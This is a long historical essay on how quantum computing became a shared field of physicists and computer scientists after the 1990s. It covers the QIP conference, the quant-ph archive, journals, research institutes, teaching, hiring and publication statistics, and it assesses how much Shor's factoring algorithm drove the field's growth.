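In the late 1990s, a young researcher who wanted to stay in quantum computing needed an audience, somewhere to publish and an employer. Physics and computer science each provided these for their own members, and over about ten years people in the new field built shared versions. The field's main theory conference is now QIP (Quantum Information Processing), which, oddly, computer scientists founded because they wanted a meeting with less physics in it.

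### QIP

The first meeting, called Algorithms in Quantum Information Processing, took place in January 1998 at the University of Aarhus in Denmark. The host was BRICS, a computer science research centre. The organisers noted that physics and physicists took up a large part of the many existing conferences on the subject (BRICS, 1998). They thought such meetings useful for teaching computer scientists the necessary physics, but also wanted one "devoted entirely to the computer science side of the field". They welcomed topics related to physics but excluded particular hardware designs.

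Most of the 28 invited speakers and most of the programme committee were computer scientists or mathematicians. But the organisers were open to physicists. BRICS had just begun a joint project with the university's physics institute, and Benioff and Bennett were among the speakers. The organisers scheduled at most six talks a day to leave time for people to work together.

The second workshop, at DePaul University in Chicago in January 1999, was by invitation only. DePaul University (1998) expected 100 participants, whom its press office called the world's foremost thinkers on quantum computing. AQIP '99's *Algorithms in Quantum Information processing* (1998) repeated the Aarhus rule against hardware almost word for word. However, the physicists Benioff, DiVincenzo and Ekert had joined the programme committee, and the published schedule (AQIP '99, 1998) had much more physics. Peres and David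 Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, spoke about correlations between entangled particles, and Zurek spoke about decoherence.

On Thursday morning Kitaev gave a talk called "Quantum NP", and Lance Fortnow of the University of Chicago followed with "One complexity theorist's view of quantum computing". NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Kitaev had defined a quantum version of the class and shown that one of its hardest problems is to estimate the lowest energy of a system of interacting particles. Condensed matter physicists had been calculating such energies for decades. They learned from the result that even a quantum computer would probably fail in the worst cases, and complexity theorists gained a natural problem to study.

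The workshop had dropped "Algorithms" from its name by 2000. CWI's *QIP 2001 Program* (2001) lists 20 invited speakers for the fourth workshop, in Amsterdam, including Farhi on adiabatic computing and Gerard 't Hooft, who had shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on particle theory. Raussendorf had ten minutes in an open session to explain his measurement-based computer. One of the 25 posters was about quantum dots made of silicon and germanium, the kind of hardware that the organisers in Aarhus had ruled out.

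Under its charter, the QIP conference publishes no proceedings, so that speakers can present work they have already published elsewhere. This rule made it much easier for both computer scientists and physicists to take part. Computer scientists publish their best work in the proceedings of selective conferences such as STOC and FOCS. Physicists publish in journals, and a conference talk counts for little on its own. If QIP had published proceedings, a computer scientist would have had to choose between QIP and STOC, and a physicist would have had to publish a result in a volume that few physics departments valued. The charter also calls for a programme committee drawn from both fields, and for the committee to accept almost any poster that is on topic and not clearly wrong, because many people can get travel money only if they are presenting something.

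QIP's recent meetings have drawn nearly 1,000 people, about a third of them early in their careers, according to the conference. It met in Riga in January 2026 and will next meet in Singapore in February 2027. Topics for the Singapore meeting include complexity, cryptography, error correction, the foundations of quantum mechanics and the physics of many particles. Papers on all these topics go through the same selection process and must meet the same standard.

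QIP is still a theory conference, so it brought computer scientists together with theoretical physicists more than with people who build quantum computers. Experimenters have had their own meetings. One programme from Gordon Research Conferences, which runs small specialist meetings, has a full morning on superconducting qubits and an evening on other solid-state hardware.

Some other events covered the whole field. From May to August 1999, the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, England, ran a programme whose four organisers were an expert in quantum optics, a cosmologist, Zurek and Robert Solovay, the mathematician of the Solovay–Kitaev theorem. Knight, Solovay and colleagues report in *Complexity, Computation and the Physics of Information* that about 100 researchers from chemistry, physics, mathematics and computer science came to its main workshop. Haroche, who three years earlier had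 called the quantum computer the experimenter's nightmare, presented new experimental work. Participants argued over whether the experiments with molecules in liquids counted as quantum computing. The organisers were not impartial when they called the workshop the field's most important event of 1999, but the programme did have a concrete result. Many of the Europeans used it to write joint applications to the European Union, which then committed 16 million euros to the field.

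### quant-ph

By the time Shor found his algorithm in April 1994, physicists had been sharing papers through an electronic archive at Los Alamos, now called arXiv, since August 1991. Anyone could read the papers there without waiting for referees. Los Alamos Science (1994) shows that by the spring of 1994 the archive had sections for particle theory, astrophysics, condensed matter and economics, among others. Papers on quantum theory that fitted nowhere else often went to the particle theorists' section, and those theorists complained about the clutter.

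Shor's draft circulated by email and was not posted there, which is why Kitaev could not get it in Moscow. Email worked well among people who already knew one another but was much worse at reaching a talented stranger at a poor institute abroad, and such people matter a great deal to a small field.

The archive's section for quantum physics, quant-ph, opened on 21 December 1994. Its managers created it to make room in particle theory, and nothing suggests they had Shor in mind. They asked for theoretical, experimental and philosophical papers on quantum phenomena. *Authors and titles for December 1994* (1994) shows 21 entries for the first month, nine of them cross-listed from other sections. They include papers on squeezed light, black holes and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The only ones on quantum computation were by Karl Svozil, a physicist in Vienna who had filed them under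 particle theory.

Researchers in quantum computing soon adopted the arXiv preprint server. Shor posted the full version of his factoring paper there in August 1995, and a computing journal published it in 1997. Kitaev posted his own version of the factoring algorithm in November 1995, which allowed Preskill to read it in California.

The quant-ph archive was especially useful because the two disciplines published in different places. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, the Los Alamos group, posted their work on the threshold theorem in October 1996, and it appeared in scientific journals in 1998. The computer scientists Aharonov and Ben-Or posted theirs in November 1996, and it appeared in the STOC proceedings in 1997. Few physicists read STOC proceedings and few complexity theorists follow physics journals, but on quant-ph anyone could read both within weeks of each other, more than a year before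 the Los Alamos work was in print. Both groups still got the kind of publication that counted for promotion in their own fields.

Computer scientists also used arXiv's quant-ph archive, although it was run by and for physicists. At QIP 2001, at least ten of the 20 invited speakers linked their abstracts to papers on quant-ph, and most of those ten were computer scientists. *Quantum Information and Computation Web-Corner* (Kok, 2001) called quant-ph the "first stop for every quantum information scientist". For its 2027 meeting, QIP would not consider a talk unless the complete paper was publicly available on arXiv by the submission deadline. The year before, authors had four extra weeks to post it.

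### A journal and a place in the physics society

Because the archive had no referees, readers had to sort good papers from bad ones, and by 2001 this was becoming a burden. Hoi-Kwong Lo, chief scientist of the quantum cryptography company MagiQ, told Physics Today's *Quantum Computing Journal* (2001) that it was "getting difficult to keep track" of the papers. They were spread over the archive and the journals of three disciplines, and the number with "entanglement" in the title had risen from 65 in 1998 to 173 in 2000.

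Lo and six others started *Quantum Information and Computation* in July 2001. Lo (2001) wrote in *Editorial* that the journal aimed to bring together computer scientists, mathematicians, and theoretical and experimental physicists. It chose managing editors from across these fields, including Wineland for experiments, Cirac for the theory of how to do them, and Richard Cleve for algorithms. Rinton Press' *New Journal* also lists Monroe, Shor and Vazirani as advisers. The first issue reviewed the theory of entanglement, and the second was to cover experiments on it.

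The journal gave the field referees who understood it. It probably didn't bring the communities together, since its editors already knew one another and its authors already shared an archive. Physics publishers tried something simpler, a "virtual journal" that collected quantum information papers from *Science*, *Nature* and many other places and sent out alerts. The American Physical Society (APS) and its partner closed the whole series of virtual journals in July 2012.

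The society was slower to formally recognize the field. In April 2002, Daniel Greenberger of City College in New York and Anton Zeilinger of the University of Vienna asked it to create a topical group, one of its smaller subject sections. APS's *Petition for the Creation of a Topical Group on Quantum Information* (2002) describes physicists reporting their results at conferences on other subjects and sending grant proposals to referees in other fields.

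Greenberger (2005), in *Statement by Daniel Greenberger*, illustrates the problem with a physicist who uses trapped ions to study error correction, a subject that doesn't interest people who work on ions. The society had no prizes for such work, and usually the only way to be elected a fellow was to become distinguished in some other field. Someone with the initials HM, presumably Hideo Mabuchi of Caltech, the group's first chairman, added a note in the text that the part about ions was "much less true now than it was a few years ago".

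Shor's algorithm was one of Greenberger's reasons, but probably not the main one. He had wanted to work on the foundations of quantum mechanics since he was a student in the late 1950s, when an adviser warned him to stay out of the argument between Einstein and Bohr because "when elephants fight, it's the grass that gets trampled". The petition begins with those foundations and mentions Shor's algorithm in a list of theoretical advances. People who had spent decades on the margins of physics were using the popularity of quantum computing to get a home for their own subject too.

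The society approved the group in 2004. Two weeks before the deadline for its first large meeting, in March 2005, the organisers discovered that they could accept contributed talks, and a hurried appeal brought in more than 60. Ramlagan (2009), in *Focus on APS Topical Groups*, reports that membership grew from about 600 to almost 900 in a few years, and that the group drew in engineers and computer scientists who did not usually belong to a physics society. About a third of its contributed papers were on superconducting qubits, so experimenters had a much larger place here than at QIP. A full division, the society's highest rank for a subject, needed about 1,400 members, according to APS's *Two Kinds of Outreach* (2006).

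### Institutes

The archive, the conference and the journal cost little because the people who used them were paid by other employers. Paid jobs were harder to find, since university departments were still reluctant to hire people from the new field. An institute could hire them before departments were willing to.

Oxford had one of the first institutes, the Centre for Quantum Computation, led by Ekert. By January 1999 it was part of the Clarendon Laboratory, the university's physics building. The mathematician Michele Mosca, who gave the opening tutorial on algorithms in Chicago, was a member then. The larger institutes that followed had very different sponsors.

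| Institute | Founded | Main sources of money | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter Institute, Waterloo, Canada | 1999 | Mike Lazaridis, Canada, Ontario | Theoretical physics, including quantum information and foundations |
| Institute for Quantum Information, Caltech | 2000 | National Science Foundation | Physics, computer science, electrical engineering; theory only until 2011 |
| Institute for Quantum Computing, University of Waterloo | 2002 | Lazaridis, Canada, Ontario | Physics, mathematics, computer science, engineering; theory and experiment |
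| Joint Quantum Institute, Maryland | 2006 | University of Maryland, NIST, an NSA laboratory | Mostly physics; theory and experiment |
| Centre for Quantum Technologies, Singapore | 2007 | Government of Singapore | Physics and computer science; theory and experiment |
| Joint Center for Quantum Information and Computer Science, Maryland | 2014 | University of Maryland, NIST | Computer science and physics; theory |

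Caltech's institute spent its $1 million a year mainly on people. Preskill told Zierler that he copied the particle theory group he already knew, which hired the best young scientists it could find and let them choose their own problems. He thought this was unusual in the experimental fields closest to quantum computing. The institute's leaders came from different fields from the start. Caltech named Kimble and John Doyle, an electrical engineer who studied control systems, as Preskill's deputies. Other members included the computer scientist Leonard Schulman.

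Patrick Hayden, Guifré Vidal and Frank Verstraete were among the institute's early postdocs, and all three became leading researchers. Vidal and Verstraete had each given a ten-minute talk in the open session at Amsterdam in 2001. Preskill considers the institute the most useful thing he has done for science. He is not a neutral judge, but his postdocs' careers are evidence for his view.

An institute could make appointments that a department could not, such as Kitaev's. Preskill had no power to make him a professor, which would have required Caltech's full hiring process. But the grant let him offer Kitaev a research post of similar standing, with no teaching, that needed only a committee's approval.

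The institute depended on grants and had to go through several rounds of renewal. It added its experimental half only in 2011, when it became one of the National Science Foundation's ten or so Physics Frontiers Centers. Fesenmaier describes the new institute, which had $12.6 million in funding, as growing out of the earlier collaboration between Caltech's physics and engineering divisions.

Lazaridis, who had made his fortune from the BlackBerry phone, could pay for research on quantum foundations just because he found it interesting, and Perimeter made the field one of its subjects. He did not have to persuade a funding panel, and Greenberger complained that such panels preferred research that led to new instruments. The University of Waterloo's nearby institute then added laboratories and computer scientists. Laflamme came from Los Alamos to direct it, and Mosca, who had come from Oxford,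 co-founded it. The two institutes hosted QIP together in 2004.

Singapore similarly recruited for experience when it chose Ekert to lead its centre, where he had government money to employ physicists and computer scientists together. The Maryland arrangement is unusual because the employer, NIST, is a government laboratory that awards no degrees. Its scientists can still hold joint posts at the University of Maryland and supervise students there. Five members of the programme committee in QIP's *Call for Submissions* for 2026 list both NIST and the university as their affiliation.

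Most of these institutions had substitutes. Without QIP, people would have kept meeting in Turin or at workshops like the one in Cambridge, and without the new journal they would have sent their papers to the old ones, as most did anyway. But quant-ph would probably have been harder to replace between 1995 and 1997, when error correction and the threshold theorem came from at least half a dozen places at once. A physicist could use the particle theory section instead, as Svozil did, but few computer scientists would have looked there.

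The institutes came too late to help with any of that work. They paid several years' salary to people whom few departments wanted, which no archive or conference could have done. Caltech's institute opened just as the first sizeable group of quantum information PhDs was looking for jobs.

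## Training people in both disciplines

A student who wanted to work on quantum computing in the late 1990s usually had a degree in physics, mathematics or computer science and had to learn parts of the other two. But computer scientists who wanted to design algorithms needed little physics.

### Quantum mechanics in four lectures

David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, taught his computer science students all the quantum mechanics they needed in the first four or five lectures of his quantum computing course. He mentioned this to the director of the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara over lunch in December 2001. The director replied that no application of quantum mechanics could have serious intellectual content if students could learn it after a four-hour introduction, because physicists take years to get a feeling for the subject.

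In *From Cbits to Qbits*, Mermin admitted that this was a good point. But computer scientists and mathematicians with no background in physics had quickly learned enough to make important contributions. He thought this was possible because a quantum computer is an extremely simple physical system. It has a finite number of parts with two states each, whereas physics students spend much of their effort studying particles that can be anywhere in space. Physicists also need years to learn which features of a real experiment matter and which they can ignore. People who design algorithms can skip this, just as a programmer doesn't need to know how a transistor works.

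Mermin's course starts with ordinary bits. He writes the two values of a bit as two columns of numbers, with 1 above 0 for the value 0, and 0 above 1 for the value 1. The eight values of three bits become eight columns of eight numbers, each with a single 1 and seven 0s. A reversible operation on the bits only rearranges these columns, and a matrix can describe it. Computer scientists already know all of this except the notation.

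Mermin then introduces matrices that make no sense for ordinary bits, such as the Hadamard gate, which turns a definite 0 into a column that stands for neither 0 nor 1. Used together, these matrices can still produce an operation that makes sense for ordinary bits. For example, applying Hadamard gates to both bits before and after a CNOT has the same effect as a single CNOT with the control and target exchanged. Mermin compares this to the square root of −1, which looked meaningless at first but simplified calculations with ordinary numbers. Finally, Mermin accepts the extra columns as real states, which gives students the state vectors and unitary gates of the circuit model. They then need only the rule for measurement.

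| What Mermin keeps | What he leaves out |
|---|---|
| Vectors with a finite number of entries | Particles in continuous space, and the wave equations for them |
| Unitary matrices | The forces and timings that produce each operation |
| The rule for the odds of each measurement result | The need to settle what a quantum state really is |

Some physicists were appalled that Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, never appeared. In 2001 a quantum optics specialist asked Mermin, "Where is h-bar?!" (h-bar is a version of the constant). An engineer needs the constant to work out how long a laser pulse must last to perform a gate, but an algorithm designer can treat the finished gate as just a matrix. Mermin thought the complaint confused computer science with computer engineering.

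Mermin's lectures cover enough physics for Shor's algorithm and quantum search. Error correction also requires assuming that whatever the qubits interact with obeys the same rules, and adiabatic computing requires broader knowledge of quantum theory. Mermin relied on informal evidence from his own classes and from computer scientists who had already succeeded. Education researchers have found that students often give up the classical picture of the world only partly, according to *The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* (2022). Most of that research looked at ordinary quantum mechanics courses, but the problem probably exists in quantum computing classes too.

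### What physicists had to learn

Jan Florjanczyk took the opposite route, studying physics and mathematics before starting a master's degree in computer science at McGill University in Montreal. His supervisor there was Patrick Hayden, one of the Caltech institute's early postdocs. *The Bachelor in Quantum Information Science and why it won't happen* (Florjanczyk, 2010) describes a physics education that contained both too much and too little. Physics students typically take two or three courses in quantum mechanics, covering wave equations and the hydrogen atom. Florjanczyk called this "the long way" to the circuit model.

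He had lacked a background in algorithm design and complexity theory, and he did not think people could pick these up as they went along, because designing even simple algorithms took as much practice as solving problems in physics. If he and Mermin are both right, computer scientists could start work on quantum algorithms sooner than physicists could. But Mermin thought building a quantum computer took many years of experience with quantum mechanics.

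Florjanczyk also considered whether a university could teach quantum computing as a bachelor's degree, and decided against it. Students need linear algebra to understand quantum states, and they need to understand quantum states before they can understand a Hadamard gate, so the quantum computing would come very late in the degree. A specialised degree would also make it harder for students to change direction, and he thought the field benefited from having people with different educational backgrounds.

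### Lecture notes and a textbook

Preskill first taught quantum computing at Caltech in 1997–98, when quantum error correction was only two years old. He posted his lecture notes online more or less as he gave the lectures. His class probably had a few dozen students at most, but he told Zierler that thousands of people read the notes, and that many still tell him the notes were their introduction to the field.

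Preskill and Kitaev taught the course together the following year, and by 2000–01 it had grown from two terms to three. According to Preskill's *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219*, the course is for physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. He tells students that an earlier course in quantum mechanics would be useful but may not be essential, and he reviews the necessary information theory, coding theory and complexity theory.

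Mark Wilde, a postdoctoral fellow at McGill, wrote in the same newsletter as Florjanczyk that many graduate courses had appeared since Preskill's, including ones at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Waterloo. Students could also learn from teachers at other universities. For example, Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, recommended that his class read lecture notes by Vazirani, a complexity theorist at Berkeley (Preskill 2018).

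Most of these students also used the same textbook, Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), which has about 60 pages on quantum mechanics and 50 on computer science before it covers circuits in detail. Nielsen and Chuang explain in the preface that newcomers had found it difficult to get an overview of the field because it moved so fast and crossed so many disciplines. Freedman, who had come to the field from topology, wrote in his endorsement of the book that even collecting the essential material had been a challenge.

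The table gives the order of topics in the textbook and in two versions of Preskill's notes, leaving out the introductions.

| Preskill's notes, late 1990s | Nielsen and Chuang, 2000 | Preskill's notes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum states and measurement | Quantum mechanics | Quantum states and measurement |
| Entanglement | Computer science | Entanglement |
| Information theory | Circuits | Circuits |
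| Circuits and algorithms | Fourier transform, then search | Algorithms |
| Error correction | Physical hardware | Error correction |
| | Noise and error correction | Topological computing |
| | Information theory | Information theory |

Preskill originally taught information theory before algorithms, but later moved it to the end, where Nielsen and Chuang had put it. He may have had his own reasons, but the two main introductions now follow much the same order.

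Teachers in both disciplines recommended the book. Preskill (2005) lists it as a general reference in *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*, and so did the computer scientist Luca Trevisan for his Stanford course, *CS 259Q* (2012). Wilde reports that people called it the field's "bible". By 2017 an undergraduate course at the University of Texas at Austin could attract about 60 students. Their teacher, Aaronson, writes in *Lecture notes! Intro to Quantum Information Science* that most were computer scientists, but many came from physics, mathematics and electrical engineering.

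### Shared offices

At Caltech's institute, Preskill put a computer scientist in the same office as a physicist "so those guys would talk", he told Zierler. Sharing offices cost nothing and suited people who already had doctorates and were unlikely to take another degree. The only evidence that it worked is anecdotal. Many of the postdocs did very well afterwards, but Preskill had chosen them because they were outstanding, and they might have done as well in separate offices.

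Preskill thinks such conversations also influenced a professor, Oskar Painter, who had a leading laboratory at Caltech for studying the quantum behaviour of small mechanical devices. Painter switched to superconducting qubits, and Preskill thinks this was largely because of discussions at the institute's annual retreat.

Dave Bacon, who later became one of Preskill's postdocs, also entered the field through a conversation. He arrived at Berkeley in 1997 with a physics degree and spent a year on astrophysics courses. When he became curious about quantum algorithms, he emailed Vazirani and got no reply. Then Daniel Lidar, a postdoc in the chemistry department, explained error correction to him in a café. "And I was hooked," writes Bacon (2009), in *What Am I?*

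### A joint doctorate at Waterloo

Around 2010, the University of Waterloo introduced a graduate programme in quantum information that it runs with six departments, including physics, chemistry and computer science. Each student belongs to one department, meets its requirements and earns a degree with a title such as "PhD in Chemistry (Quantum Information)". Waterloo's *Graduate degree requirements* also list two courses that every student must take, one on quantum information processing and one on how to implement it, so computer scientists have to learn about hardware and experimental physicists about algorithms.

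Doctoral students take two more quantum courses and complete a research seminar, a comprehensive examination and a thesis in the field. According to the University of Waterloo, those who enter the physics version straight from a bachelor's degree take six one-term courses: four quantum courses, one core physics course and one other approved course. They don't have to take an ordinary computer science course. The programme thus requires about as little of the other discipline as Mermin did, and it gives students a qualification that an ordinary department will recognise.

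### The first graduates look for jobs

There are much better records of what the early graduates studied than of what happened to them. Much of the evidence for the 2000s comes from Bacon's blog, and he was looking for a job himself for part of that time.

Bacon (2005), in *Theory Like Software*, counted only four quantum information theorists whom US physics departments had hired in the six years to early 2005, and he blamed the departments' doubts about the field. Experimenters also had difficulty getting hired, but less than theorists did, because departments believed experimenters could move to other subjects if quantum computing failed. Bacon thought the departments had misjudged the risk, because an experimenter might specialise in a kind of hardware that failed, whereas most theory, like most software, would work on whichever kind succeeded.

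In 2009, after half a year of job interviews, Bacon complained that people constantly asked him whether he was a physicist or a computer scientist. He decided he was neither, because he wanted to build a quantum computer. One physicist had advised him not to tell employers that.

Around 2010, Bacon quoted an interview in which Lidar said that many of the first students and postdocs trained in the field were struggling to find faculty jobs in the United States and had to look abroad. A department chair disagreed in the comments. The chair had offered jobs to two quantum information specialists, who both declined, and thought jobs were scarce only at research universities. Another reader said they had left academia after a PhD because there were no jobs.

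In *US Quantum Computing Theory CS Hires?*, Bacon also tried to list the theorists US universities had hired since 2001. The list has twelve in computer science and computer engineering and nine in physics. Kitaev is counted in both groups, so the total is 20 people, or about two a year for the whole country. Four of the 20 had been postdocs at Caltech's institute, and three of them went to computer science departments, even though a physicist ran the institute.

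On these figures, the two disciplines were about equally reluctant to hire quantum theorists. But Bacon was sure he had missed people, found it hard to decide which atomic physicists to count, and had no figures for how many people applied. If experimenters did as much better than theorists as he thought, physics departments probably hired more people from the field overall. Other theorists were having trouble too. According to *Theory Jobs 2011* (2011), far too many theoretical computer scientists were taking one postdoc after another or leaving for industry and finance.

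Bacon gave up his own post at the University of Washington in June 2011 to become a software engineer at Google. The job had nothing to do with quantum computing, but Bacon (2011) suggested that the field might need him again in a decade.

The best figures on later careers come from Caltech. In August 2024, IQIM, the successor to Preskill's original institute, listed 80 former postdocs who had become professors or senior researchers.

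| Where they worked in 2024 | Former postdocs |
|---|---|
| US universities | 20 |
| US companies | 17 |
| US national laboratories | 5 |
| Europe | 20 |
| Canada | 8 |
| Asia, Australia and the Middle East | 10 |

Nearly half of them were outside the United States, which fits Lidar's complaint, though many may have come from abroad originally. The list leaves out anyone who did not reach such a position, so it can't show how risky the career was. It also shows only where people ended up, so Bacon appears on it as a success, at Google.

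Computer science departments were still short of quantum specialists 25 years after Shor's algorithm. In about 2019 the NSF acknowledged their "inadequate research capacity" in the subject and offered to help pay for new professors. It gave 13 departments $750,000 each, according to Stony Brook University's *CS Department Wins NSF Quantum Fellows Award*. Yale's computer science department hired its first quantum computing specialist in the 2020–21 season, UChicago reports. He had given more than a dozen job talks, which suggests that many departments were trying to hire quantum specialists by then.

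Some universities have also stopped making candidates choose between the disciplines. Chuang holds a joint post at MIT in physics and in electrical engineering and computer science. Since 2012, Caltech has hired twelve young professors in quantum science, in departments ranging from chemistry to computer science. New York University's *Tenure-Track Faculty Position in Computational Quantum Sciences and Quantum Information Theory* (November 2024) invited applications to the computer science and physics departments together.

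## How complete the merger was, and how much Shor's result caused

Physicists and computer scientists in quantum computing came to share an archive, a theory conference and a textbook, but most still belonged to either a physics or a computer science department. Publication records show roughly how far the merger went. They also show roughly when the field began to grow, which helps in judging how much of that growth Shor's algorithm caused.

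### Counting papers and authors

In *A portrait of the collaboration network in quantum information*, Brito, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) mapped who had written papers together on quant-ph from 1994 to 2020. They used the 80,165 papers whose main section was quant-ph.

| Year | Papers that year | Authors so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 12 | 22 |
| 1995 | 335 | 368 |
| 2000 | 1,519 | 3,720 |
| 2005 | 2,864 | 10,116 |
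| 2011 | 3,590 | 20,693 |

The jump from 12 papers to 335 means very little, because quant-ph opened on 21 December 1994 and the first row covers only eleven days. The counts also exaggerate growth over the next few years, since physicists in every subject were taking up arXiv at the time. arXiv's founder expected about 100 papers a year, according to Banks (2015), but it received 400 in the first six months, and by 2001 thousands were arriving every month. A physicist who had worked on entanglement since 1990 but first posted a paper in 1998 counts as a new author that year.

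The author count also can never fall, because it includes everyone who posted one paper and left. Of the authors up to 2020, 46% had posted only one. The sample also includes many papers about other parts of quantum physics. Brito and colleagues defend it by pointing out that chains of co-authorship connect 87.5% of the authors. But physicists with different interests also write papers together, so the connected authors don't necessarily work on quantum information.

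Journal databases avoid the problem with arXiv. Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues searched one for papers on quantum computing, information, communication and measurement (*Quantum technology 2.0*, 2021). They found at most a dozen a year before 1990. Between 1991 and 2010 the annual number grew by a factor of 42, compared with ten for climate research and about two for the whole database. This is strong evidence of real growth, although a field that starts with so few papers can multiply quickly. Changes in vocabulary probably also added to the measured increase. Monroe and Wineland were designing a quantum gate before they knew the term, so a keyword search would have missed their work.

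### A field rooted in physics

None of these figures show whether computer scientists and physicists were working together. The best test would be to count papers written jointly by people from computer science and physics departments, but arXiv's records don't include authors' employers. Researchers have instead counted the journals' subjects, and the answer depends heavily on which publications they include.

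| Study | What it covers | Physics | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seskir and Aydinoglu | Quantum technologies, journal articles only | About 85%, with optics | Not given |
| Dhawan and colleagues | "Quantum computing" only, 2007–16, with conference papers | 39.6% | 44.9% |
| Conde-Torres and colleagues | Quantum computing and related subjects to May 2025, with conference papers | 30.3% | 24.5% |

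*The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies* (Seskir and Aydinoglu, 2021) concluded that the subject was "deeply rooted in physics". But it left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their best work, and included hardware and measurement. *Global Publications Output in Quantum Computing Research* (Dhawan, Gupta and Bhusan, 2018) searched for a single phrase and found slightly more computer science papers than physics papers, with many counted as both, but the physics papers received more than twice as many citations on average.

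Physicists and computer scientists still publish in different places. Of the papers collected for *Mapping the quantum computing landscape* (Conde-Torres, Seco-González and colleagues, 2026), about 5,000 appeared in the *Physical Review* journals in the top ten and about 1,000 in *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, the leading computer science series. Computer scientists also still meet at STOC and FOCS, while experimenters meet at the American Physical Society.

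Physicists and computer scientists read much of the same work. About one in six of the articles that Seskir and Aydinoglu analysed in detail cites Nielsen and Chuang's textbook. Ichikawa (2022), in *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research*, linked papers from 2014 to 2020 whenever they cited the same sources. Any two papers were, on average, two links apart. The papers still fell into distinct groups, with separate ones for superconducting qubits, silicon qubits and algorithms. Researchers from both disciplines had built a common field but continued to specialise within it, much as the circuit model allows.

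### The timing of the growth

Quantum computing began to grow quickly before Shor's algorithm appeared in April 1994, which is evidence against the algorithm having caused the merger. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) tested how well a model of epidemics describes the growth of six fields. In the model, researchers pick up an idea from people already working on it, spend a few years learning, and then publish and pass it on. The number of authors in quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years and began to rise quickly in the late 1980s. The model fitted best when new people began to enter the pool of potential recruits in 1990, four years before Shor's result.

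This is a weak reason to doubt that Shor started the growth. The team chose when recruitment starts in its model, and acknowledged that other versions might fit as well. The numbers before 1994 were also tiny. Ichikawa, using a narrower search, found that publications on quantum computation were "almost negligible until 1993" and began to increase in 1994.

Bettencourt and colleagues also compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors. At first the two grew in proportion. Later, a year with twice as many new authors had about 2.6 times as many new papers, which the team took as a sign that the field had found productive methods. They date the change to around 1994–95, which would fit the timing of Shor's algorithm. But they say the new pattern applies only in years with about 1,000 or more new authors. Their database has roughly 7,500 authors up to 2005, so the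 field can't have gained 1,000 a year from 1995 onwards. The change probably came several years later than they say, when the field also had much more funding.

Co-authorship patterns are better evidence for 1994–95. In most successful fields, researchers have more co-authors on average as the field grows. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) found that this did not happen in quantum computing until 1994–95, and they attribute the delay to the lack of a unified set of concepts. It never happened in cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could occur in a simple tabletop apparatus. Cold fusion attracted more than 1,600 authors, but they had no reliable experiment or theory to share. In *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser estimate that separate groups in quantum computing joined into one large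 network when the field had about 171 authors. The figures for cosmic strings and cosmological inflation, two subjects within theoretical physics, were similar (178 and 121), so crossing a disciplinary boundary did not noticeably delay the formation of a single network.

Something important therefore happened around 1994 or 1995, but it can't be identified from the statistics. Those two years brought Shor's algorithm, the Cirac–Zoller proposal, the NIST gate, the first error-correcting codes and quant-ph. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur contrast quantum computing, which developed slowly, with carbon nanotubes, where research grew explosively after one identifiable discovery.

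### What was in place before April 1994

The history of the separate parts gives a better idea of what Shor's result added.

| Part of the merger | Before April 1994 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Universal machine, circuits, black-box speed-ups, Simon's algorithm | Factoring, small universal gate sets, error correction |
| Hardware | Cooling, control and readout of single ions; a plan to entangle two | Cirac–Zoller proposal, NIST gate |
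| Collaboration | Quantum cryptography, teleportation, workshops in Turin | QIP, institutes, joint training |
| Publication | arXiv, used mainly by physicists | quant-ph, field journals |
| Money | Salaries from IBM, Bell Labs and universities | Army, NSA, DARPA, European Union, NSF |

The largest change was in funding and organisation. Most of the ideas and techniques for a first quantum gate already existed, but theorists and experimenters had no reason to pay attention to each other. Shor's algorithm gave them one, and the existing work let it have an effect quickly. If Shor had found it in 1975, there would have been no circuit model to describe it and no way to control a single ion, and it might have stayed a curiosity for years.

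### Removing one cause at a time

If Shor had not found his factoring algorithm in 1994, someone else would probably have found one within a few years. Simon's rejected paper already contained much of the method, and Kitaev worked out his own version after hearing that factoring was possible on a quantum computer. The merger might have started later and gone much the same way.

A world in which quantum computers can't factor quickly is harder to judge. Complexity theorists would still have had Simon's black-box problem, and physicists would still have wanted to simulate quantum systems. In 1996 Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, found a quantum algorithm that searches an unsorted list of a million items in about a thousand steps. Papers in the collection by Conde-Torres and colleagues cite Grover's algorithm slightly more often than the conference version of Shor's. But Grover's audience was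 already interested because of factoring, and a speedup of this size would worry a spy agency much less. Wineland's group would still have entangled ions for its clocks. The field would probably have been smaller, with fewer computer scientists and a larger share of work on quantum cryptography and the foundations of physics.

The first funding came before the threshold theorem, so the merger could start without a full solution to error correction, though sustaining the attempt to build a machine probably required one. If Haroche and Raimond had been right that noise made large quantum computers impractical, the agencies would have learned that RSA was safe from such machines and had little reason to continue. Theorists could have kept working on quantum complexity and cryptography, neither of which requires a large machine.

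Without error correction, physicists and computer scientists would also have lost their best joint problem. It required knowledge of noise, codes and computation, and it left plenty for newcomers to do, whereas Shor's factoring algorithm was a finished result to which a physicist could have nothing to add. Ichikawa notes that an unusual number of highly cited papers date from 1995 to 1999, including Shor's nine-qubit code and Steane's code. But the effects of error correction and the factoring algorithm are hard to separate, because Shor looked for codes to make his algorithm usable, and hardly anyone had followed up Peres's 1985 code before then.

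Without money from the security agencies, theorists with permanent posts could have managed, but American experimenters would have had few other sources of funding until about 2000. Glickman's account suggests that arguments about national competition could have brought in some money even without the threat to ciphers.

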